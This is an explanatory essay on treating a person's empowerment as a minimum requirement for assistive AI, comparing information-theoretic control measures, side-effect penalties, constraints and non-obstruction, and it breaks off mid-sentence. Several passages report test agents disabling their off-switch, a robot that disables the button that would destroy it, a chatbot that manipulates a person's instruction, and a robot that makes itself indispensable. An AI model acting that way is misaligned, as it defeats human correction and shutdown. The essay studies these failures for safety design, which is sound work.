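# Human empowerment as a minimum requirement rather than an objective for assistive AI

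## What does it mean to treat a person's control as a floor instead of a goal?

An assistive AI is a robot or program that works alongside a person to make something easier for them. It might steady a drone while the person steers, or shift heavy boxes out of a corridor. Designers would like it to help with whatever the person is trying to do, but that is often hard to tell. People act clumsily, change their minds, and want things that aren't on the list of possible goals. One line of research avoids guessing the goal by having the AI look after the person's empowerment, which is how much they are able to bring about, whatever they turn out to want.

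An AI can treat a person's control as its goal and push it as high as possible. Or it can have another job, such as cleaning a house, and do that job under a rule that the person's control must never fall below a set level. This rule is an empowerment floor, and the level is its threshold, τ. Researchers have built assistants that maximise control or earn a reward for it. The floor is still mostly a proposal, and the case for it rests on what went wrong with those assistants and on some arithmetic.

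### Counting control in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of control general enough to cover a bacterium in sugar, a chimpanzee in a troop and a person with a bank account. They treated acting as a kind of signalling. An agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of actions, and some steps later it reads its own sensor. The more the reading reveals about the actions, the more influence the agent had. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

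E = max I(A; S), taking the maximum over p(a)

A is the agent's sequence of actions, and S is what the agent senses afterward. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information S provides about A. The maximum is taken over every probability distribution p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions, so E measures the most influence the agent could have, whether or not it ever acts that way. E is zero when the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses. In work on assistance, A usually stands for the person's actions and S for the later state of the world. This differs slightly from the original definition because it also counts influence that the person cannot perceive.

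If every action has exactly one result, a person's empowerment depends only on how many different outcomes they can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) work through this case in *Empowerment*, a later survey. Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about the outcome before the action is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterward. Here, knowing the action settles the outcome, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) is left to maximise. H(S) is greatest when all N reachable outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log2 N. A person who can choose with certainty among two outcomes therefore has 1 bit of empowerment, among four 2 bits, and among eight 3 bits.

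Outcomes add to a person's control only if they are different and reachable. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors around a person. One door is too small to get through and two others lead to the same place, so opening the right two gives the person as much control as opening all four. Control also depends on reliability. A switch that always works gives 1 bit of control, but one that does the opposite of what the person wanted one time in ten gives only about 0.53 bits.

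Somebody also has to decide which differences in outcome count. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in Crafter, a survival game, and counted only differences in what the agent was carrying. Had they included the health meter, an agent could have earned credit for being able to make itself ill. The same choice arises when empowerment is a floor. A person locked in a room with three working lamps can produce eight patterns of light, so they have 3 bits of empowerment if lamps count.

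Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it is about potential. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version they call effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and measures the influence of the person's actions under the behaviour that the person and the AI actually follow. Their full quantity adds up this influence over time, with later moments counting for less:

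E(π_H, π_R) = expected sum over t of γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

π_H and π_R are the behaviour of the human and the robot, a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the state at that time, s⁺ is a state at some randomly drawn later moment, and γ is a discount factor below 1. As Ji and colleagues put the distinction, potential empowerment rates a state, and effective empowerment rates a way of behaving from that state. Someone with four open doors who always leaves by the same one has 2 bits of the former and none of the latter. A floor on effective empowerment could therefore sound the alarm over a habit, with every door still open. On the other hand, a floor on potential empowerment would credit people with options they don't know about and will never use.

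### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear reading in terms of getting what one wants. Their alternative, human power, starts from goals:

I = log2 of the sum, over all goals g, of C_g^ζ

A goal here is a set of states of the world that the person might want. The sum runs over every goal the person could have, and the AI makes no assumption about which one they hold. C_g is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the person attains goal g from their current situation, discounted for delay. To calculate it, the AI must model how the person would behave if they had that goal, how other people behave, and what the AI itself will do. The exponent ζ (zeta) is larger than 1 and sets how much reliability counts.

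Without the exponent ζ, the measure would rate a person who can choose between two coin tosses as having the same power as a person who can choose between two certain outcomes. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), compares these cases. For the certain outcomes, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, each attainable with probability one half, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)^ζ. With ζ = 1, this is also 2. With ζ = 2, which the 2026 paper treats as the natural choice, it is 1, which gives zero bits for the coin tosses and 1 bit for the certain outcomes.

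When a person can attain any of k goals with certainty, human power and empowerment both equal log2 k. Once people make mistakes, the two can differ a lot. Heitzig and Potham consider a menu with k items and a person who usually picks the item they want but makes mistakes more often as the menu grows. With ζ and the person's rationality parameter both set to 2, their formula puts the best menu at about six items. A menu of twenty would give 4.3 bits of empowerment but only about 0.6 bits of human power, because the person would get the item they wanted just 28% of the time. No menu length would give this person 2 bits of human power, so a floor of 2 bits means little unless the measure is specified.

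### What happened when assistants maximised control

Du and colleagues tested empowerment as a way to help people whose goals the assistant doesn't know. They gave the assistant an ordinary task reward plus a bonus for the person's empowerment. In one test, heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks. A second assistant tried to infer the person's goal from their movements. When the person started in the middle of the grid and any square might be the goal, the person reached it in half of the trials with the goal-inferring assistant, which sometimes put a block on the goal square. With the empowerment assistant, the person reached the goal every time, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 1.9 with an assistant that knew the goal. Goal inference did better when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was correct.

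They then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags, with an AI copilot sharing the controls. Computing real empowerment would have been too slow, so they trained the copilot with a bonus based on how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. This is decent evidence that attention to a person's control can help real people, although the experiment used a rough stand-in for empowerment and treated it as a bonus rather than a floor.

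Myers and colleagues trained an assistant on effective empowerment alone, using learned representations of likely future states instead of random continuations. In a cramped kitchen in the game Overcooked, their assistant and a simulated cook scored 91, against 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 5 with the AvE method. No real people took part. Myers and colleagues also proved that higher effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward, under assumptions including that people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that the assistant looks far enough ahead.

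Assistance that works well on average over all possible goals can still fail someone with one particular goal. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues found that the weight on empowerment had to be small, and they settled on 0.001 after searching from 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps empowerment high because a craft in the air can still go anywhere, unlike one on the ground, but it prevents the player from landing.

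Salge and colleagues had already described the general problem, which is that an algorithm that maximises empowerment won't seek out a state with low empowerment, even if somebody wants to reach it. The simplest case is a goal at the far end of a narrow tunnel. On open ground a person can step in any of four directions or stand still, which makes five outcomes, or 2.3 bits of empowerment over a single step. In the tunnel they can go forward, go back or stay put, which is 1.6 bits. At the goal they can only turn back or stay, which is 1 bit. The person has to lose empowerment to reach the goal, so an assistant that maximises their empowerment does best by keeping them out of the tunnel. Looking more steps ahead reduces the problem if the person has time to walk out again, because the open ground is still among their outcomes, but it doesn't help if the tunnel has no way back.

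Much of ordinary life is like that tunnel. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, which leaves them far fewer options for holidays. People wouldn't want an assistant to try to stop the family from having the child.

A better measure does not remove the difficulty, because some of it comes from the maximising. Heitzig and Potham analyse a toy case in which a person can do more with a robot's help than without it, and the robot can disable the button that would destroy it. For most settings of their parameters, a robot that pursues human power will disable the button, since its destruction would permanently lower the person's power. A floor gives the robot no reason to protect itself if τ is no higher than what the person can manage without the robot, though the robot's task might still give it one.

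### Four designs and three plans

Suppose a home robot is choosing how to clean an eight-room house. It has to stack furniture while it works, and some of the stacks block doors. Each plan earns a reward R for the cleaning and leaves the person with empowerment E, measured as the number of rooms they can still reach.

- Plan A has reward 10 and leaves two rooms open, so E is 1 bit.
- Plan B has reward 7 and leaves four rooms open, so E is 2 bits.
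- Plan C has reward 5 and leaves all eight rooms open, so E is 3 bits.

The robot's designers could give it any of four instructions. In the table, the positive weight w is the amount of reward that one bit is worth, and τ is 2 bits.

| Design | Formula | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise control | maximise E | C |
| Weighted sum | maximise R + wE | A if w is below 2.5, C if w is above 2.5 |
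| Floor | maximise R subject to E ≥ τ | B |
| Saturating value | maximise R + w·min(E, τ) | A if w is below 3, B if w is above 3 |

A robot that maximises the person's control picks C and ignores the cleaning. A robot that treats control as a floor rules out A, which leaves the person too little control, and picks B because it earns more reward than C.

An agent that maximizes the weighted sum, the design Du and colleagues tested, never picks B at any weight except by mistake. Going from A to B loses 3 units of reward and gains one bit, while going from B to C loses only 2 units and gains another. Any weight high enough to justify the first step therefore also justifies the second. This depends on the numbers. If B had a reward of 8, every weight between 2 and 3 would select it. Still, a designer who wants "enough control, and then the best cleaning" cannot always get it by tuning w. Side-effect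 penalties, a related family of methods, also weigh lost control against reward.

With a saturating value, the person's third bit adds no value for the robot, so it never chooses C. Below the threshold, though, enough reward can still outweigh a loss of control. At w = 4 the robot prefers B, but it would switch to A if the reward for A rose from 10 to 12. Under the floor, it would still choose B even if A's reward rose to 1,000. A floor differs from a goal in that no amount of reward can make the robot reduce the person's control below τ. The obvious objection is that if the extra reward for A came from putting out a fire, most people would want the robot to block the doors for ten minutes, which the floor forbids.

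A floor alone also doesn't solve the tunnel problem. If τ is 1 bit, the person can go in and reach the end, but if τ is 2 bits, the assistant has to keep them out, just as the maximiser did. The problem is worse in Lunar Lander. The game ends at touchdown, after which nothing the player does has any effect, so any threshold above zero would forbid landing if the floor covered every moment. The small bonus that Du and colleagues used did allow landing. A workable floor would therefore need some way to let people give up their own control when they choose to, which the formula E ≥ τ lacks.

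### How developed the idea is

The closest thing to a proposed floor here is a single sentence in Heitzig and Potham. They first combine individual human power into a long-term total, L, which covers everyone affected, runs over future time and gives extra weight to the people with the least power. They note that an AI could then optimise something else, provided that L never decreases, or that it never falls below its starting value. The second rule would let a robot that had opened up extra rooms close them again later, whereas the first would make every improvement the new minimum. They add that such a condition might be infeasible, meaning that no available course of action would satisfy it, and they don't discuss constraints further.

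They instead analyse soft maximisation, in which the robot picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. The chance of each action is proportional to 2^(β·Q), where Q is the long-term human power it leads to and β sets how hard the robot maximises. They keep β finite because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximised the measure could damage those aspects. That worry is sensible, but soft maximisation is no substitute for a floor. If the bits in the cleaning example stand in for Q and β is 1, the robot picks C four times in seven, B twice and A once. So one time in seven it leaves the person with two rooms, and the quality of the cleaning has no effect on the choice. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests of the approach to a companion paper.

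Measurement has advanced faster, and now works in far larger worlds than the grids of earlier work. Ji and colleagues trained agents in Crafter that learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear. Their method gives a lower bound on empowerment by learning skills and checking how well the results reveal which skill the agent used. A lower bound suits a floor, because if the estimate is above τ, the true value is too. But the agents were measuring their own empowerment, with full access to their own actions. An assistant would have to estimate another person's empowerment, and Myers and colleagues list the need to observe the person's actions as one of the main limits of their method.

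## How does a floor differ from a penalty on side effects?

A cleaning robot that earns reward only for cleaning has no reason to avoid breaking a vase. Researchers call such damage a side effect, and since nobody can list every side effect in advance, they have looked for general penalties that discourage them. The best-tested penalties protect options, which makes them the most similar to the empowerment floor. Unlike the floor, a penalty lets the robot give up any option if the task reward is high enough.

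### Attainable utility preservation

Designers often get a reward wrong and fix it later, but the fix comes too late if a robot has already broken factory equipment. The robot can't know what the corrected goal will be, so *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method meant to keep the robot able to pursue many different goals.

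The designers first pick a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent never has to pursue. For each one, the agent learns its attainable utility, meaning how well it could do at that goal if it tried. Before acting, it compares the attainable utility it would have after the action with what it would have after doing nothing for one step. It adds up the sizes of these differences, ignoring whether they are gains or losses, and divides by the total attainable utility after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. The result, multiplied by a weight λ, comes off the task reward:

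R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, s the situation, a the action and ∅ doing nothing. Q_i is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, with attainable utilities of 0.8 and 0.4 if the robot stands still. Pushing a crate would lower the first to 0.5 and raise the second to 0.6. The absolute differences add up to 0.5. With a scale of 1.2 and λ at 0.67, the penalty for the push is 0.28 units of reward.

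The baseline here is doing nothing at this step, starting from the present situation. If the agent compared the world with its starting state instead, it would also be penalized for changes other people made, which would give it a reason to prevent them.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with a different side effect to avoid. The agent could push a crate permanently into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that would break it, or block a pallet on its way to a person. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model avoided all five side effects. An ordinary learning agent failed the first three tests. The auxiliary goals were random, and five of them were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues think this suggests that attainable utilities tend to rise and fall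 together, so that protecting a few goals protects many others.

Those worlds had at most dozens of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. SafeLife has billions of states, and an agent can wreck its patterns of living cells just by walking past them. The paper used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network produced from random exploration, and compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

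| SafeLife task | AUP's side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These are good results for a penalty that contains no information about which cells matter. They are less impressive compared with those of a cruder penalty on any change from the starting state, which caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the four tasks, though the agent earned less reward with it. The outcome also depended on λ, which the experimenters gradually raised to 0.1 during training. With a final value of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and with higher values it stopped moving.

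### Two related methods

AUP grew out of an earlier measure, relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Their agent asks how easily it could get to every possible state of the world, and pays for the average loss compared with a baseline:

d = average over all states x of max(reach from baseline to x − reach from here to x, 0)

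Reachability is 1 for a state the agent is already in and falls toward 0 as the state gets further away or becomes unreachable. The relative reachability penalty averages over all states, so it is sensitive to the size of the damage. A simpler penalty on being unable to return to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the crate world, that simpler penalty failed completely because both ways of moving the crate were irreversible and so were penalized equally, while relative reachability led the agent to push the crate to where it could still move it.

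In their 2023 review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel express AUP and relative reachability with one formula, a weighted sum of some function of the differences in value. AUP uses the absolute difference, while relative reachability counts only losses.

The future-task method turns the penalty into a reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) supposed that the agent might later get an unknown task in the same surroundings, and rewarded it for staying able to do that task. On its own, this reward led the agent in a simulated sushi restaurant to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because some future task might need the sushi. They therefore gave the agent credit for a task only up to the level it would have reached by default. In a world without chance, this capped reward creates the same incentives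 as relative reachability. It is also a saturating value, since credit stops rising at the default level.

With the default in place, an exact version left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in the three other worlds where it could run. A neural-network approximation could also handle a larger puzzle with three boxes, where it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without such a reward.

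### Prices, gains and levels

AUP penalizes an agent for losing options but does not forbid it, and in the gridworld experiments the agent can still gain by accepting the penalty. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and after that it can achieve none of the auxiliary goals. Finishing therefore removes all its attainable utility, and the penalty is exactly λ. Since the reward for finishing is 1, the agent nets 1 − λ. At the default λ of 0.67, it nets 0.33 and finishes. If λ is above 1, it never finishes. Any floor above zero on attainable utility would have ruled out finishing whatever the reward, just as it would have ruled out touchdown in Lunar Lander.

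Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty for this reason. In their 2018 paper, they give the example of a robot that has to make an omelette. A constraint that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid breaking the eggs, however much anyone wanted the omelette. With a penalty, the designers can hope that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, and that the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. This is a strong argument against a limit set at the starting level, but a weaker one against floors in general, because a floor somewhat below the starting level leaves room for broken eggs, though not for emergencies like the fire.

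The penalty's weight, λ, also has to be set correctly. Designers usually start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the useful range can be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting λ during operation, with guarantees on the rate of violations, which makes the penalty more like a limit.

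AUP also penalizes the agent for increasing the protected quantity, which is partly perverse for an assistant. If that quantity were a person's control, AUP would penalize a robot as much for unlocking a door for them as for locking one. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant where an AI finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air but has a reason not to use it because of the penalty.

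The argument for penalizing gains as well as losses comes from the off-switch. An agent that expects to be shut down can raise its attainable utility by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In the *Conservative Agency* tests, agents disabled the switch under both the version of AUP that counted only losses and relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues found the same split between penalties that count only losses and those that also count gains in their own off-switch experiment when the baseline was an agent that had never acted. However, as Naiff and Goel explain, an agent can get around a limit on its own power by building a second agent that isn't subject to the limit, but this doesn't help it get around a rule against losing abilities.

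Later work differs on whether to penalise gains as well as losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's comparison with doing nothing but penalises only harmful effects. A floor doesn't penalise gains either, so it gives an assistant no reason to avoid expanding a person's options. But it also doesn't limit what the AI gains for itself, unless that pushes the person below τ. The off-switch argument is about the AI's own abilities, which all these penalties measure, so it doesn't show that an assistant should be penalised for increasing a person's control.

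The third difference is that AUP penalizes changes, whereas a floor sets a minimum level. Suppose a robot can repeatedly earn 2 units of reward by taking away one bit of a person's control, with a penalty of 1 unit per bit. If the person starts with 3 bits, the robot does this three times and leaves them with none, because the penalty for the last bit is no higher than for the first. A floor of 2 bits stops the robot after it has taken one.

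A penalty on side effects measures change against a baseline, and doing nothing can be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an AI driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. The AI would receive no penalty for spilling coffee, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A floor with a fixed τ doesn't need this comparison. Heitzig and Potham suggest a rule that long-term power must not fall below its starting value, which uses the starting situation only once, to set the floor.

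However, a floor shares a weakness with a penalty on lost empowerment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment can stay the same when one reachable state replaces another, so they doubted that such a penalty would catch every side effect. If a robot seals four rooms and opens four others, the person still has 2 bits of empowerment, even if one of the sealed rooms is their bedroom. Relative reachability would count each lost room. Separate limits for particular rooms would also catch the swap, but someone would have to list the rooms, and these methods were meant to avoid such lists.

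### The three plans with a penalty

The cleaning robot's three plans, A (reward 10, 1 bit left), B (7, 2 bits) and C (5, 3 bits), show how much the choice between a penalty and a floor can matter. Doing nothing would leave 3 bits, so suppose we subtract λ from the robot's reward for each bit below 3. No plan leaves more than 3 bits, so it doesn't matter here whether the penalty also counts gains in control.

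| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | A |
| λ = 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | A or C |
| λ = 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | C |
| λ = 3, task rewards doubled | 14 | 11 | 10 | A |
| Floor of 2 bits, either set of rewards | forbidden | allowed | allowed | B |

The penalty ranks the plans as the weighted sum did, with λ in place of w, so the robot again switches from A to C at λ = 2.5 and never chooses B. If a designer lowers λ from 3 to 2, the robot goes from blocking nothing to leaving the person two rooms.

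Plotting the plans on a graph, with control on one axis and reward on the other, shows why. A straight line from A to C passes through a reward of 7.5 at 2 bits. B has a reward of only 7, so it lies below the line, and a weighted sum can never select a point below such a line. *Position* (2025), an argument for constraints in deep learning, shows the same thing with a smooth curve, where the task is to make cos(x) small, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) under a limit. With a penalty of c times sin(x), the total is lowest at one end of the range. If c is less than 1, the solution breaks the limit, and if c is more than 1, it stays further inside the limit than necessary and does worse at the task. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with a handful of fixed actions, where no set of weights finds every action that is a best available compromise.

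The last two rows of the table show a second problem. Doubling every task reward changes nothing about the house or about which cleaning is better, but it moves the penalised robot from C to A. The scaling step in AUP doesn't prevent this, because it adjusts for the units of the auxiliary goals, not those of the task reward. Turner and colleagues note that λ has to be multiplied by the same number as the task reward to keep the behaviour unchanged. A threshold in bits doesn't have to be adjusted when the task reward is rescaled.

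### When a price and a limit give the same result

The dent disappears if the robot may choose its plan at random. If it tosses a coin between A and C, it earns 7.5 and leaves 2 bits on average. That beats B and still meets a floor of 2 bits if the floor applies to the average. At a λ of 2.5, this mixture also ties with A and C for best, so the floor now has a matching λ.

This holds much more widely. The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which an agent makes a sequence of choices to maximise reward while keeping its expected total costs within limits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of randomised behaviours, limits and penalties give the same set of best compromises. The penalty weight that matches a given limit is called a Lagrange multiplier. *State Augmented Constrained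 Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates the result and stresses that it holds even though the problem isn't convex in the agent's behaviour. The set of achievable averages is still convex, because randomising fills in the dents.

The coin toss meets the floor only on average. Half the time, the robot carries out plan A and leaves the person in the house with two rooms. If the floor has to hold every time, the coin toss violates it, and B is again the best plan. Setting λ = 2.5 also doesn't determine how often the robot chooses A, because choosing A every time scores just as well as the coin toss. The same λ matches every average floor between 1 and 3 bits.

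A floor and a penalty can also fail to match for other reasons. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) notes that designers often prefer behaviour without randomness because it is safer and easier to account for, but ruling out randomness brings back the dents in the trade-off curve. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case where the agent is unsure how its surroundings work and has to plan for the worst. This creates a gap between the results of the limit and those of the best penalty, which closes only when the uncertainty is gone. The CMDP results also concern quantities that add up from step to step. Effective empowerment depends on the whole pattern of behaviour of the person and the AI, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover a floor on it.

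### Putting the constraint first

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) works out what it takes for a constraint to hold against any reward. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child. The paper studies an earlier stage, where the AI is the child and a "mother" network teaches it to care about others.

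Balogh builds a small world where people get thirsty and ask the AI for water. The AI can serve them, replace the water if it is poisoned, or work on a separate task that earns it reward. It has two steps to answer a request. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1, based on the least harm the AI could still guarantee after taking it. The AI may take any action that scores at least one half, and it picks the one it values most. If no action scores that high, it may take only the highest-scoring ones. The score has to account for later steps because, with poisoned water and two steps left, continuing the other task harms nobody yet but leaves too little time to replace the water and then serve it.

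Balogh's Proposition 1 asks which ways of adjusting the AI's own values will always keep its choice among the permitted actions. It doesn't matter how the permitted set was drawn up, as long as it isn't empty. The proposition has six parts:

1. The guarantee holds exactly when every adjusted value that a forbidden action could have is lower than every value that the best permitted action could have.
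2. It fails if the adjusted value of some forbidden action can grow without limit. This rules out subtracting a fixed penalty, or multiplying by a fixed positive factor, when the AI's own values are unbounded.
3. If the values of permitted actions stay as they are and own values can be any number, the only adjustment that works is to set forbidden actions to minus infinity, which is a veto.
4. If own values always lie between −M and M, subtracting a penalty c from forbidden actions is enough exactly when c is greater than 2M.
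5. With one permitted action worth R and one forbidden action worth r before the penalty, the AI is sure to choose the permitted one exactly when r − c is less than R.
6. Among adjustments that never raise a value and always work, the veto lowers values the least. Any adjustment that works and treats all permitted actions by the same increasing rule leads to the same choices as the veto.

The 2M in part 4 comes from the worst case, where the forbidden action is worth M and the best permitted one is worth −M. A penalty of c reduces the forbidden action's worth to M − c, which is below −M only if c exceeds 2M. At exactly 2M the two can tie. Part 5 shows that a large enough task reward outweighs a fixed penalty. Serving water gives the AI 3 units of thanks, so with a penalty of 10 it prefers harm once its own task is worth more than 13, and with a penalty of 1,000 once the task is worth more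 than 1,003.

The penalty in these results is a fixed amount subtracted for doing something forbidden, whereas λ in the cleaning example was a penalty per bit. If the robot loses 4 for leaving the person with less than 2 bits, and nothing for losses above that level, then A is worth 6, B is worth 7 and C is worth 5. The robot therefore chooses B, which no λ could make it do. If the rewards double, it chooses A instead, because A is then worth 16 and B only 14. If the designers know that values will always lie between −10 and 10, a fixed penalty of more than 20 works as well as a floor. For an AI whose values include everything it might gain over years of operation, a trustworthy bound M may be hard to find.

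Balogh also tested the veto. In five runs, the reward for the AI's own task rose from 2 to 60 after the mother network was gone, while harm stayed at the unavoidable level. In a separate comparison, an unrestricted AI caused avoidable harm in 144 of 162 starting situations, and AIs with a learned version of the veto caused none. The restricted AIs earned about a third as much reward for themselves. These guarantees depend on a tiny world with known rules and on nobody tampering with the veto.

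The constraint guards against harm to others but does not protect their options. Balogh contrasts it with AUP, which preserves the agent's own options. Failing to answer a request counts as a harm, so the AI must help people as well as avoid poisoning them. But if the AI could lock a person in a room, doing so would count as harmless as long as the water arrived on time. The experiments are therefore evidence about putting a constraint ahead of reward, not about empowerment floors. Proposition 1 also applies to floors, because a designer could define the permitted actions as those that keep E at or above τ. If no action met the floor, Balogh's fallback would permit only the actions that leave the person with the most control.

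## What changes when the goals measured are the person's and not the AI's?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises a robot for changing how well the robot itself could pursue other goals. A person nearby can lose a lot of control without affecting the penalty. Suppose a robot shares a four-room house with a person and locks two of the rooms while it works. The robot carries the only key, a transmitter that opens the locks as it approaches. It can reach every room as quickly as before, so its attainable utilities stay the same and the penalty is zero at any λ. The person can now reach only two rooms instead of four, so their empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.

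Auxiliary goals about the person wouldn't help. One such goal might be for the person to be in the locked study. The robot could still achieve that by opening the door, so AUP wouldn't penalise it for locking the door. But AUP would penalise the robot for giving the person the transmitter, because the robot would lose its own access.

In a 2021 interview, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, raised this problem with Alex Turner, the AUP papers' lead author. Filan said that when a robot breaks a vase, the loss seems to be the owner's and not the robot's. Turner replied that a person's possible actions are hard to quantify, and argued for using the robot as a stand-in. If the person can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, the person's prospects can only fall so far. Turner added that this assumes the robot's abilities track the person's, which isn't always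 true. In the locked house, the argument works if the robot opens the door whenever the person asks. But AUP only preserves the robot's ability to open the door, and gives it no reason to do so.

### One floor for each goal

In 2020 Turner had proposed a condition on the person's side, called non-obstruction. It starts with a set S of goals that the person might have. For each goal P, V_P is the person's attainable utility, meaning the payoff they can expect if they pursue P in the way they actually would. An AI is non-obstructive if

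V_P(AI on) ≥ V_P(AI off), for every goal P in S

Switching the AI on must not make the person worse off for any goal in the set. Each goal therefore has its own minimum, set at what the person could achieve without the AI.

A floor on a total is weaker, because a gain on one goal can make up for a loss on another. The table shows this for human power. The four goals are to use four parts of a house, and the numbers are the person's chances of achieving each goal, ignoring delay. When ζ is 2, human power is log2 of the sum of the squares of these chances.

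| | Bedroom | Kitchen | Study | Garden | Human power | Floor of 1 bit on the total | One floor per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 bit | | |
| Assistant X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | allowed | forbidden |
| Assistant Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 bits | allowed | forbidden |
| Assistant Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 bits | allowed | allowed |

Assistant X shuts the person out of the study and the garden, yet their human power is still 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure to allow such trades. One of their axioms requires power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, because they want the AI to favour reliable options. If the minimum requirement applies to total power, the same axiom means that the AI lowers the total least by taking away the person's weakest options.

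Separate floors have a drawback too. They forbid assistant Y because it makes the garden slightly harder to use, even though most people would probably want Y. Turner's definition can allow a small decrease, and a margin of 0.1 would allow Y while still forbidding X. The same margin would not allow a larger decrease on one goal, however much the others gained.

Turner meant non-obstruction as a description of what would happen if people deployed an AI, not as a rule for the AI to follow. Somebody also has to choose the set of goals S, and a sensible choice leaves some goals out. Any AI that is switched on obstructs the goal of never switching one on, and an AI that prevents torture obstructs anyone who wants to torture. The definition also relies on a function that takes any goal and returns how the person would pursue it, and Turner accepted that nobody can write that function down in practice.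 That is acceptable in a tool for thinking about AI designs, but it's a serious gap in a minimum requirement that a robot has to meet.

### Comparing the AI with its own shutdown

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned non-obstruction into a theorem about shutting an AI down. In their model, the AI acts, the person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the AI acts again. They consider changes in what the person values, each paired with a change in how the person behaves. The AI is non-obstructive if, after every such change, the person expects to do at least as well as if the AI shut down.

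They prove that this holds exactly when the AI is obedient and ensures that the person is vigilant. An AI is obedient if it always shuts down on request, and a person is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would be better off with one. The theorem covers only changes of values that leave the person as vigilant as before.

An AI can know what a person wants, act on it, and still be obstructive. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the person's instruction and then does the opposite of what they say. It has worked out the person's values, so it still shuts down when it should. But it is obstructive because, if the person only wanted it to obey, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

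The choice of baseline matters because an AI can pass the test by making itself indispensable. Suppose a robot rewires a house so that the heating works only while the robot is on. Life without the robot was worth 0, life with it is worth −2, and shutting it down now would be worth −10. The robot passes because −2 is better than −10, but it fails Turner's version, which compares it with never having been switched on. Carey and Everitt address this with a condition they call caution, which requires that shutting the AI down never leave the person below a neutral level of utility.

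They also propose an algorithm that maximises any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution. Its form is close to that of an empowerment floor, but vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function. As they point out, a designer who had that function could simply have the AI maximise it. Measures that cover many possible goals avoid this problem.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

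Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added the prospects of others to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes its task, its last reward becomes

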